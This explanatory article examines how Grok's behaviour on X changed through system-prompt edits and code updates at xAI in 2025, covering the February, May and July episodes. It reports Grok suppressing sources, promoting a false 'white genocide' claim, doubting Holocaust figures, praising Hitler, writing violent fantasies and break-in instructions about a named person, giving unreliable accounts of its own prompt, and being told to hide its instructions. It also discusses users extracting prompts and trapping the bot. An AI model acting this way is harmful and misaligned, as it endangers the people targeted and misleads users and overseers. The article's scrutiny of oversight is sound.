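# Unauthorized and unreviewed changes to Grok's behavior at xAI in 2025

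## What decides how Grok answers, and who can change it?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and still controls. Several times in 2025, Grok's public behavior changed suddenly because someone inside xAI had changed its instructions or the software that assembles them. In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), and in July it praised Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed the May replies on an unauthorized edit and the July replies on a code update that revived old instructions.

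xAI released the first Grok in November 2023. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network that used to be Twitter, so that one company both trained the model and ran the network on which it posted. xAI became a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and then changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) in October.

People can use Grok in an app, on a website, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The episodes of 2025 mostly concern the @grok bot, an automated account on X. Users could first tag it in their posts in early March 2025, as heise online reported in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Someone types "@grok is this accurate?" under a post, and the bot answers in the same thread, often in fewer than 450 characters. Everyone who opens the thread sees the answer.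 *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of sexualized images, gathered about 2 million public Grok conversations in just over five weeks of early 2026, a number limited by the study's own cap on requests.

### The layers behind a reply

A large language model uses numbers called weights to predict what follows a stretch of text, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Grok's replies on X depend on its weights, the text that xAI's systems feed into the model, and any checks on the output before users see it.

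The first step is pretraining, in which xAI runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a short technical document on the model's training and tests, states that the text for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, included public internet data, data from outside suppliers, data from users or contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. One employee can't easily redo this step alone, because it takes a research team, a data center and usually months. Grok 4.5 gives a rough idea of the delay. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* puts the end of its pretraining data in January 2026, and the model reached the public that July.

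Outsiders see very little of pretraining. The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores what the company discloses, mainly about Grok 3. xAI scored zero on all twenty questions about training data. The company has since started to publish training data summaries for models on the European market, but these are coarse. In the *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026), for example, xAI ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest option on the form.

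Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights again, using a smaller and more deliberate set of examples and rewards. For Grok 4, xAI used ratings from people, answers that software can check, grades from other models, and worked examples of specific skills. Much of a model's disposition, meaning its tendency to respond in a certain way across many conversations, comes from this stage. Typically, the training staff can change it, as can, less directly, the people who write or rate the examples. X's help page mentions human reviewers called "AI Tutors" who curate data sets. A new round of fine-tuning usually takes weeks. Grok 4.6 is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, according to SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026), and it reached the European market 29 days after Grok 4.5. That interval is only a rough guide to how long the work took, because it may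 have begun before Grok 4.5 went on sale. Outsiders can notice the results of fine-tuning, but they cannot inspect the examples or the rewards.

After training, the weights stay fixed until the company replaces them. The controls described below act on the text that goes into the model or comes out of it.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's message to instruct the model. It may set a tone, forbid a subject, or tell the model how to treat a kind of source. Models follow it because of their training. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes training models to obey an "instruction hierarchy", in which some instructions override others, and calls system prompts "high priority instructions". An ordinary user of the Grok website cannot replace xAI's prompt. Other companies that use the API can write their own prompts, but xAI may still put its own text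 before theirs. It does this with Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, by adding a fixed opening passage about its safety policy, according to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (xAI, 2025).

xAI reports in its Grok 4 model card that adding instructions to the system prompt "sharply reduces rates of deception and political bias". To test for political bias, the company asked mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and then the reverse, and had another model score the difference in sentiment between the two answers from 0 to 1. It published only one figure for each measure (an average bias of 0.36 and a dishonesty rate of 0.43), so outsiders can't calculate the size of the reduction. xAI named these instructions as its *primary* safeguard against such tendencies. Its main protection against a slanted or deceptive Grok was therefore text that an employee with the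 right access could rewrite in an afternoon.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote in a post that an employee had pushed an edit to Grok in February 2025 "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), reproduces the post.

The system prompt is also the layer that outsiders can see best. Since May 2025, xAI has posted prompts for the Grok assistant and the @grok bot in a public GitHub repository, and Stanford CRFM gave it a point for doing so. But xAI chooses what to upload, and the published prompts may not match the ones in use. Willison said that xAI updates the repository manually, and he found that one line xAI blamed for the July posts appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

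### Code before the model and filters after it

Such a gap can arise from upstream code, the software that runs before the model and assembles its input. The model behind the @grok bot receives one long text, in which this software has joined the system prompt to the user's question, posts from the thread and sometimes search results. xAI's GitHub page lists the prompt repository's main language as Jinja, a templating language. The files contain fixed sentences, along with slots that a program fills in and conditions that it checks each time the prompt is used. Someone who reads the template therefore knows roughly how the text is put together, but not what the finished text says. If the program adds instructions from elsewhere, the template does not change.

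At this stage, Grok can also run a live search of X and the internet. The model's own output determines whether it does, so strangers' posts can end up in the text it uses to compose an answer. In July 2025 xAI disclosed an example, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. When asked for its surname, Grok 4, which had none, searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about itself.

Software engineers maintain upstream code, and a company can typically deploy a new version within minutes or hours. xAI dated its July code update to about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 and noticed the bad replies the next morning. Outsiders normally can't see this code. They can infer something from strange replies, but they can't determine from a reply alone whether the cause lies in the weights, the prompt, or the assembly.

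Testing has the same difficulty. xAI's July statement, which the page *Groks instructies* reproduces at length, describes testing a new model twice before it goes to the bot, first alone and then connected to the bot's own prompt and tools. Only the second round can catch a fault in the assembly code, because that code is not running in the first. To catch such faults, someone must repeat the second round whenever the code changes, not only when the model does.

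The last layer is the output filters, which are separate programs, often small models, that check a draft reply and can block it. Input filters do the same to a user's request before it reaches the model. In its 2025 framework, xAI described using both kinds for queries about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism, with a brief refusal as the reply. Engineers or safety staff typically control this layer, and a new rule can take effect as fast as any other software change. During the July episode, for example, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", CBS News reported. xAI has named topics that it filters but has not published the filters' working rules, so outsiders mostly learn of them when a request fails.

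### Why a prompt edit is fast and retraining is slow

The model doesn't retain its prompt between requests, so the system supplies it again each time from a file or database on xAI's servers. Once an employee changes the stored text and the servers load it, everyone who tags @grok gets a reply based on the new version. Users don't have to download anything, so a change can reach all of them within minutes, and xAI can reverse it just as quickly.

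Retraining Grok takes more work than editing its prompt. Staff must collect or write examples, train the model on a large number of chips, test the new weights for damage to other abilities, and then swap them in. During the July episode, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said a real repair would probably need retraining and called filters and prompt tweaks "Band-Aids". The comments appeared in a news story that Value the Markets reposted as *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

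xAI worked at both speeds that month. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this and noted in the same file that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The quick layer thus often serves as a patch over the slow one, which is a legitimate use and also a reason why companies want to keep prompt editing easy.

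### Code review

Software companies' standard defense against hasty or malicious edits is code review, in which a second person must approve a change before it goes live. The reviewer compares the old and new lines side by side and can ask questions or request corrections before approving. Many companies configure their systems to reject any change without this approval, and keep a log of who wrote and who approved each line.

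Code review can fail in well-known ways. An administrator may be able to bypass it. A prompt may sit in a settings panel that the review system does not cover, even though it covers the surrounding code. A tired reviewer can also approve forty lines without reading them, leaving a record of approval but no real check. xAI had a review process for prompts before May 2025. In a statement printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" and promised further measures to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review.

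### Authorized is not the same as reviewed

That statement contains two separate claims. xAI called the May edit an "unauthorized modification", which is about whether the person had the right to make the change. It also wrote that somebody had got around the review, which is about whether a second person effectively examined the change before it went live. Press reports tend to treat these as one claim. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes both, but its headline mentions only the rogue tampering. A change can be authorized but not effectively reviewed, or reviewed but not authorized, as these invented examples show.

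| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | An engineer responsible for the prompt drafts a line asking for shorter answers. A colleague tests it and approves it. | The same engineer, who has every right to edit the prompt, adds a line at midnight because it seems helpful. Nobody else looks at it. |
| **Unauthorized** | An employee adds a political instruction that only senior managers may approve. The reviewer examines the wording with care and passes it, unaware of that rule. | An employee with no permission to edit the prompt uses an administrator's account to put a new instruction live. |

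Unauthorized and unreviewed edits therefore need different remedies. A company can respond to an unauthorized edit by restricting access and disciplining the person who made it. Those steps would not stop the well-meaning engineer at midnight, who had permission to make the edit and whose mistake only a mandatory review would have caught. Even a change in the top left cell, which is both authorized and reviewed, can have a bad result. If the leadership wants a slanted answer, a careful reviewer may just confirm that the new line produces it.

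Outsiders can rarely tell whether a change was permitted, since that depends on internal rules. xAI has published no organization chart for the staff who build and deploy the model, another item on which Stanford CRFM scored it zero. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists insiders among the threats the company plans for, and describes role-based access controls, under which an employee's job determines what they can open or alter. The 2025 version described only protections against theft of the model. xAI says the newer controls cover model weights, personal data and user content, but does not mention prompts. For now, xAI itself decides after the fact whether to call an employee's change "unauthorized", and it has an obvious motive to do so when it is in trouble.

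xAI applied it in May and, in its known statements, did not apply it in July. The July account, which Engadget quoted in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, speaks of "an update to an upstream code path" that brought back "deprecated instructions", meaning instructions the company had retired. xAI did not write that the author of the update lacked permission, and it did not write whether a second engineer had looked at it. The July update therefore has no established place in the table.

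## What changed in February and May 2025, and is xAI's account supported?

In February 2025 someone at xAI added a sentence to Grok's system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok bases many of its answers on search results, so the instruction removed evidence from those answers. A user who asked who spreads misinformation on X would get an answer that left out the articles naming Musk or Trump, and might be unable to tell that anything was missing.

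Users caught the edit because they could read the prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that several people pointed to the new sentence on X and that xAI co-founder Babuschkin then confirmed it. He said a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made a change "that they thought would help". Babuschkin wrote that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that xAI removed the sentence as soon as people objected. He added, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," although people outside xAI had found the problem after the sentence was live.

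Nobody disputes the wording, since users saw it and Babuschkin acknowledged it. Outsiders have only Babuschkin's word on who made the edit, why they made it and whether Musk was involved. He also left open whether the edit was unauthorized. He wrote that the employee had asked nobody, which makes the change unreviewed, but he did not say that the employee lacked permission to edit the prompt. Either xAI had no mandatory review for prompt changes in February, or the employee got around it. In May, xAI mentioned an "existing" review process but did not say when it began.

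The motive Babuschkin described is at least plausible. A week earlier, users had shared screenshots in which Grok answered that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it. An employee who wanted to help had therefore just seen colleagues correct an embarrassing answer about the same two men.

When Fortune, which published Nolan's story, asked Grok the question, its reply included "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation in tests in April, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using less visible controls, such as fine-tuning. A routine model update or different search results could also explain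 the shift. When someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

### The edit of May 14

The subject of the May edit was already in the news. On May 12, the Trump administration welcomed a first group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. They were Afrikaners, members of the white minority that ruled the country under apartheid. Trump says they face a "genocide", which the South African government strongly denies. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) noted that a South African court had found in February that such claims were untrue.

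On Tuesday, the day before Grok's behavior changed, Musk shared a video of a South African road lined with white crosses and commented "So many crosses". The post he shared said each cross represented a murdered white farmer. When X users asked Grok that day whether this was true, it publicly contradicted Musk, answering that the crosses belonged to the Witkruis Monument, which commemorates murdered farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* recounts the exchange.

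xAI dates the edit to about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14. Users noticed strange replies that afternoon, so several hours passed before the problem became widely known. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder.

One user posted a photo of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. Grok replied that it could not identify the place and that the question was "likely not tied to South Africa's farm attack debate", but then discussed that debate. It added that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave Grok a photo from the Westminster dog show and asked, "is this true?" The answer began with the claim of white genocide and went on to discuss "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title uses a word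 for a white farmer (Newsday, 2025).

Not every reply supported the claim of "white genocide". The edit made Grok raise the subject almost everywhere, but it was much less effective at making Grok take a side. When asked how many times the streaming service HBO Max had changed its name, Grok answered and then turned to South Africa. It wrote that courts and experts attributed the farm attacks to general crime, and that it remained "skeptical of both narratives", according to Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025). A reply about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson gave his statistics and then found "no conclusive evidence of genocide per mainstream analyses".

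Nobody outside the company knows how many such replies there were. Ars Technica's *xAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa* (2025) found "dozens if not hundreds" of them by searching the bot's posts, and many disappeared shortly before the article was published. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reproduced the behavior from several accounts, so the screenshots were not all fakes.

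A research data set can't fill the gap. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from threads involving the bot between March and early October 2025, but they warn that the worst replies may have disappeared before collection. They released post IDs rather than text, so other researchers must fetch each post from X and cannot recover deleted ones. The public record for May 14 therefore consists mainly of screenshots, archived copies and the tests reporters ran that day.

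The replies stopped within hours. By Thursday morning, Grok was telling CNBC that no one had programmed it to promote "white genocide" or similar conspiracies. xAI said nothing publicly until late Thursday, nearly two days after the edit, when it attributed the replies to an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt. It said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's "internal policies and core values". The company also said that someone had circumvented code review, and it promised to publish its prompts, tighten that review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

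### Did the change really sit in the prompt?

xAI's technical claim is the best supported part of its account. Before the company had explained anything, two computer scientists independently pointed to the system prompt in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasoned from the irrelevance of the replies. If someone had altered the weights in a careful way, he said, the effect would have appeared only in answers to relevant questions. A change to the weights would also have taken much longer than this one, which he thought somebody had rolled out "quickly and haphazardly".

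Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also considered the system prompt a likely cause but named two alternatives. One was that xAI had fine-tuned the model too heavily on new examples, so that Grok applied the new pattern everywhere. The other was steering, in which engineers find the numerical patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept and amplify them. Riedl said nobody does this by accident. In 2024 Anthropic, a rival company, steered a demonstration version of its chatbot Claude to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything.

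Steering could explain why Grok kept bringing up South Africa as well as a prompt edit could, and engineers can switch it off quickly, but it would take a lot of work to produce such a clumsy result. A prompt edit also easily explains why Grok apologized when users complained that it was off topic, then went straight back to South Africa. When one person asked "you ok?", Grok wrote two more sentences about white genocide before promising to keep its replies on point. The prompt comes with every request, so an apology in one reply doesn't remove the instruction from the next.

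Talking Points Memo's *Grok's 'White Genocide' Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, by a group of computer scientists, also describes a test of whether a short instruction would be enough to produce replies like Grok's. Researchers placed text before users' questions that told a model to treat the genocide claims as true and to cite chants such as "Kill the Boer", and they got similar replies. This makes a prompt edit plausible, but it does not reveal the wording of xAI's edit, because many different sentences could produce such replies.

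The time of the edit is less certain, because only xAI has given it and no outsider has seen the log. Axios mentioned a flurry of users who shared similar replies "over the past few days", which would put some of the replies before May 14. But Axios could not verify those screenshots, and the other reports describe a sudden start on May 14. If any of the earlier replies were genuine, someone had either made an earlier edit or been testing one.

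### The instruction that Grok recited

xAI never published the sentence that it removed. The closest thing to a text came from Grok itself. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, shared an exchange in which Grok offered what it called its "verbatim" system prompt. According to this text, Grok was to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to treat farm attacks and the chant as racially motivated. It was to acknowledge that the issue was complex but still include this perspective, "even if the query is unrelated". Landymore, in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*, quotes the passage, along with Tufekci's own caution that Grok might have made it up.

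A model can sometimes recite its prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of the text it is processing and the model can copy it. But it can also invent a prompt, because plausible instructions are a likely continuation of a request for hidden ones. Defector made this argument about Tufekci's exchange, saying that if the recited text was true, that would be an accident.

Grok also had ample material from which to invent the text. By Wednesday afternoon, many posts on X, which Grok can search, speculated that somebody had ordered it to talk about white genocide. CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to discuss the topic, a question that suggested the answer. Grok's response cited X posts and news reports about its behavior. From these it concluded that it "appears I was instructed", and that the likely source "aligns with Elon Musk's influence, given his public statements".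 That was a guess based on information any user could read.

Still, some evidence suggests that the recited text is genuine. Several of Grok's replies mentioned an instruction to accept white genocide as real when nobody had asked about the prompt, and their wording is close to the text that Tufekci obtained. The text would also explain why Grok so often called the matter complex but kept bringing it up. But Grok could have picked up the phrase from its own earlier public posts, which people were copying all over X. Better evidence would be the same long passage, repeated word for word in several new conversations with search turned off. Nobody is known to have obtained this before xAI restored the old prompt.

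The recited text also conflicts with another expert's explanation. Golbeck thought that someone had "hard-coded" a response, because the replies kept making nearly identical points, and had mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If the recited text is real, Grok was explicitly instructed to raise the subject in answer to unrelated questions, so there was no such mistake. xAI's description, a "specific response on a political topic", fits both the recited text and an instruction that was meant only for questions about South Africa but affected other answers too. xAI could have settled the matter by publishing the instruction.

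### Fraser's "Post Analysis" hypothesis

Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, doubted that the recited wording was real but thought it described roughly what had happened. He suggested that the instruction was given to a separate program rather than placed in Grok's main prompt. In his hypothesis, this program, which users never see and which has access to the web and X, first examines the post a user asks about. It then writes a "Post Analysis", which is added to Grok's input before it replies. If somebody instructed the program to bring up white genocide, the subject would appear in Grok's input every time, and Grok would treat it as part of the user's question.

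Fraser drew on several replies in which Grok mentioned a "Post Analysis". These replies have the weaknesses already described, since they are also a model's reports about its own input. But they are somewhat more persuasive than the recited prompt, because an odd label that recurs is harder to explain as a guess at what the questioner wants to hear. The reply about the landscape photo also fits Fraser's account. Grok called the photo "likely not tied" to the farm attack debate, which is a strange thing to deny unless something in its input had connected the two.

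xAI placed the edit in "the Grok response bot's prompt on X", which at first sight contradicts Fraser. It may not, because a company could use that phrase for any of the instructions behind the bot, including those for a helper program. The difference matters for anyone who wants to check on Grok from outside. As Fraser pointed out, a user who extracted the main prompt would find nothing there, and xAI could still "pass it content instructions that you're not supposed to see". The hypothesis remains unconfirmed.

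### The replies about the Holocaust

On May 15, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok answered about six million, citing historical records, but then wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. The Independent (2025) noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimization of the number of victims.

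When another user asked for the reason the next day, Grok answered that its skepticism "was due to an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). In another reply, it called the episode a "programming error" that xAI had corrected by May 15 and blamed on a rogue employee. In a third, which Futurism quoted, it described its original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical" and in line with historical debates, although historians are not debating whether the figure is a political invention.

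These explanations have almost no value as evidence. Grok answered Friday's question using that day's prompt, so it could not check the instructions that had shaped Thursday's answer. It could find xAI's statement, published the night before, and the news coverage of it. Its answers about an unauthorized change and a rogue employee probably repeated that material and applied it to a case that xAI had not mentioned. xAI did not clarify whether the Holocaust reply had anything to do with the edit.

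The South Africa and Holocaust replies may be connected. The prompt that Grok recited to Tufekci includes an instruction to "highlight the need for more primary data while remaining skeptical of mainstream narratives", and in the Holocaust reply Grok complained that "primary evidence" was missing. The Decoder considered it possible that Grok had carried this attitude over from South Africa to the Holocaust. But Grok may have invented the prompt it recited, and the dates also weaken the argument, because the South Africa replies had died down on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday.

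Grok's doubts about the Holocaust may have a simpler explanation in the prompt that xAI stood by. The instructions the company published on GitHub that Thursday included lines that Grok was "extremely skeptical" and did "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Other answers from the same days fit those lines. For example, when asked for a biography of the actor Timothée Chalamet, Grok wrote that it was "cautious about mainstream sources claiming his career details". The New York Times' *Employee's Change Caused xAI's Chatbot to Veer Into South African Politics* (2025) took this to mean that the chatbot was operating as intended. If the Holocaust doubts did come from an approved instruction, the unauthorized edit was a convenient thing to blame. By May 21, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

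### Who made the edit?

xAI wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made", without a word about who made it. Many news organizations supplied an employee. The New York Times and Newsday both reported that an xAI employee had made the change, and CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company. Gizmodo read the statement more closely and pointed out that it strongly suggested an insider but did not use the language one would expect if the person were an employee. Gizmodo's guess was that the wording protected Musk. That is a lot to infer from a passive verb, which companies use all the time when they apologize. xAI also promised to stop "xAI employees" from modifying the prompt without review, an odd remedy if no employee had done so.

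If an employee acted alone, one would expect a hasty edit without proper testing, which the company then quickly reversed and disowned. All of this happened. Gizmodo acknowledged that some workers might have seen Grok contradict Musk about the crosses and wanted to make it side with him. That would closely resemble Babuschkin's account of the February change, in which someone tried to help without asking. An employee might also have wanted to embarrass Musk, and such a conspicuous instruction would have been ideal for that.

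xAI's silence about who made the change fits this explanation less well. xAI said that it had conducted "a thorough investigation", and a company that knows who did something can report that the person has left without naming them. In February it had described the employee as a newcomer from OpenAI. In May it gave no description, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Employers often keep disciplinary matters private, though, and anyone xAI identified would have faced a great deal of abuse online.

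The edit matched Musk's views in subject, as one would expect if the order came from above. Musk grew up in South Africa, and in 2023 he accused its president of staying silent while people pushed for "genocide of white people in South Africa". He was still posting on the subject on the day of the edit, and the next day he complained that the country would not license his satellite internet service, Starlink, "simply because I am not black". The timing also fits, since Grok had contradicted his post about the crosses the day before the edit.

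Musk's views were so well known that an employee who wanted to please him, or to make him look ridiculous, would have chosen the same subject. His views are context for the edit, but they don't show who made it, and neither does its timing. Musk was traveling in the Middle East with Trump, and 3:15 AM in California was 1:15 PM in Qatar, so the edit didn't require him to be up late, as people joked. He could have ordered it from there.

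Musk has intervened in his products before. In 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported at the time, he flew back to San Francisco to demand changes to Twitter's algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden got 29 million views and his own got 9 million. This makes it somewhat more plausible that the edit was ordered, just as the February incident makes it somewhat more plausible that an employee acted alone. xAI reversed the edit within hours and publicly called it a violation of its values, which is evidence against an order, but it would have had reason to do that anyway once the replies had become a joke. An order also need not have come from Musk. A manager could have given it, or an employee could have taken an irritated remark as a request.

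Of the three explanations, the evidence largely rules out only the third, that outsiders poisoned Grok's data by planting text where the model would learn from it or find it in a search. Poisoned training data takes effect only after a new round of training, and its effects would not disappear the same afternoon. Poisoned search results can come and go within a day, but they should have mainly affected questions about South Africa, refugees or farming, where a search would turn up the planted posts, and not questions about a dog photo or a baseball player's statistics. xAI would also have had good reason to blame outside attackers if it could, but it blamed a change to its own prompt.

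The public evidence can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations, that an employee acted alone or that the order came from above, because both would lead to the same edit, the same replies and much the same statement. xAI's claims that the change was unauthorized and that somebody bypassed code review can be checked only against records that xAI alone holds. Its change log would show whose account made the edit, and messages from that night might show whether anyone had asked for it. Platformer asked who was responsible when the statement came out, but neither the company nor Musk had answered by the time it published *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

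Former staff have since publicly described xAI's safety practices, but in connection with other matters. Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued the company in a California court in June 2026, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 before a safety presentation he planned to give its leadership, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). In October 2026, *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported on a former xAI engineer's testimony to the New York City Council about the risks of Grok and a wrongful dismissal. Neither the lawsuit nor the testimony is known to have identified who made the May edit, and as of early December 2026 no one has publicly come forward or been named.

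## What happened on X in July 2025?

In mid-June 2025, Grok told a user that political violence by the American right had been more frequent and deadly since 2016 than violence by the left. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that this had been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to have it "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". On June 21, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. Many of the suggestions were false. Czopek found claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths, and Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) mentioned Holocaust denial. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the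 company used any of this material.

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025), Musk also said an upgrade would come "in a few days", so it is unclear how much had already changed.

The next day, a user asked Grok whether a particular group was behind the "subversive" themes it had just described in Hollywood films. Grok answered that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at the major studios, and that critics blamed this for progressive content. That same Saturday, Grok also wrote that cuts to the weather services by Trump and Musk had contributed to deaths in the floods that had just hit Texas, so it had not simply moved toward Musk's opinions.

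### The published edit and the code update

xAI added new lines to the bot's published system prompt at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday, July 6. For questions about current events, statistics or subjective claims, the prompt now told Grok to look for sources "representing all parties" and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", without repeating this to the user. Another line stated that a response "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". Grok was also never to mention these instructions unless someone asked directly.

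The new line went much further than the May prompt, which had told Grok not to defer blindly to the media. The edit apparently also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results. An X user, Wyatt Walls, pointed out the removal on July 8 and attributed it to a large change two days earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Walls in *No, Grok, No* and commented that treating individual X posts as trustworthy would explain some of what followed.

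Sources disagree slightly about the date the new prompt lines were published. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gives it as Monday, citing Lucas Hansen, co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers. The Verge gives a time to the minute, which is probably right for the publication. But xAI uploads its prompts by hand, so neither date shows when Grok began to follow the new lines.

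Some replies seemed to show the effect of the edit, but their timing is uncertain. Asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok said yes and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It said no when asked the same about Republicans. Quiroz-Gutierrez treated the answer about Democrats as a result of the new prompt. But in the thread that Mowshowitz reproduced, a user objected that the published prompts hadn't changed. Either Grok gave these answers before Sunday evening, or that user had looked at an old version of the file.

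xAI made another change about a day after the published edit. At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7, it deployed an update to the upstream code. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM Pacific on Tuesday. xAI later blamed it for the worst replies, an explanation that has rivals. Outsiders could read the Sunday edit on GitHub, but they learned of the code update only from xAI's apology at the end of the week.

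### The replies of July 8

The best-known thread of that Tuesday began when a fake account under the name "Cindy Steinberg" celebrated the deaths of children at a Christian summer camp in the Texas floods, calling them "future fascists". Tufekci later noted in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* that the account was designed to stir outrage. Grok claimed that a woman in a video screenshot was Steinberg. NPR found what appeared to be the same video posted on TikTok as early as 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged seemed unrelated to the woman.

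Grok then remarked on the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites post in response to Jewish names. When users asked what this meant, it replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". Several people told Grok it had identified the wrong person. CBS News reported that Grok's posts acknowledged the mistake more than once, but that it kept making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* found the name and the phrase in other posts too.

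Far-right users noticed quickly. Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, someone asked Grok to pick a figure from 20th-century history to handle "this problem", and it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". The question was leading, but it did not name Hitler. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok approvingly described measures from the Holocaust, including camps.

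Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later said this had been "pure satire". Mowshowitz thought it was a slight exaggeration to say that Grok had "proclaimed" itself MechaHitler, because the user had worded the question as a trap. The trap was easy to avoid, though, and he doubted that any other language model would have fallen for it.

Users set many such traps that day. Neo-Nazi accounts urged the bot to recommend a second Holocaust. Mowshowitz also warned that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions that a screenshot of the reply would not show, so any single screenshot may make the bot look worse than it was. However, Engadget reported that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting. In other threads, the bot did what users openly asked.

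Users asked Grok for violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney and political analyst who often argues with racist accounts on X, and it wrote graphic descriptions of rape and murder. It also gave instructions for picking the lock on Stancil's front door, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). A law journal article, *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), adds that Grok helped one user plan a break-in. Less than four weeks earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband in their home.

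On Tuesday, Stancil asked Grok why it would now write things it had refused to write two days before. Grok answered that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters. As in May, Grok's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence about the cause. Stancil's observation is more useful because it suggests that Grok still refused such requests on Sunday, although he did not say how often anyone had tried them then.

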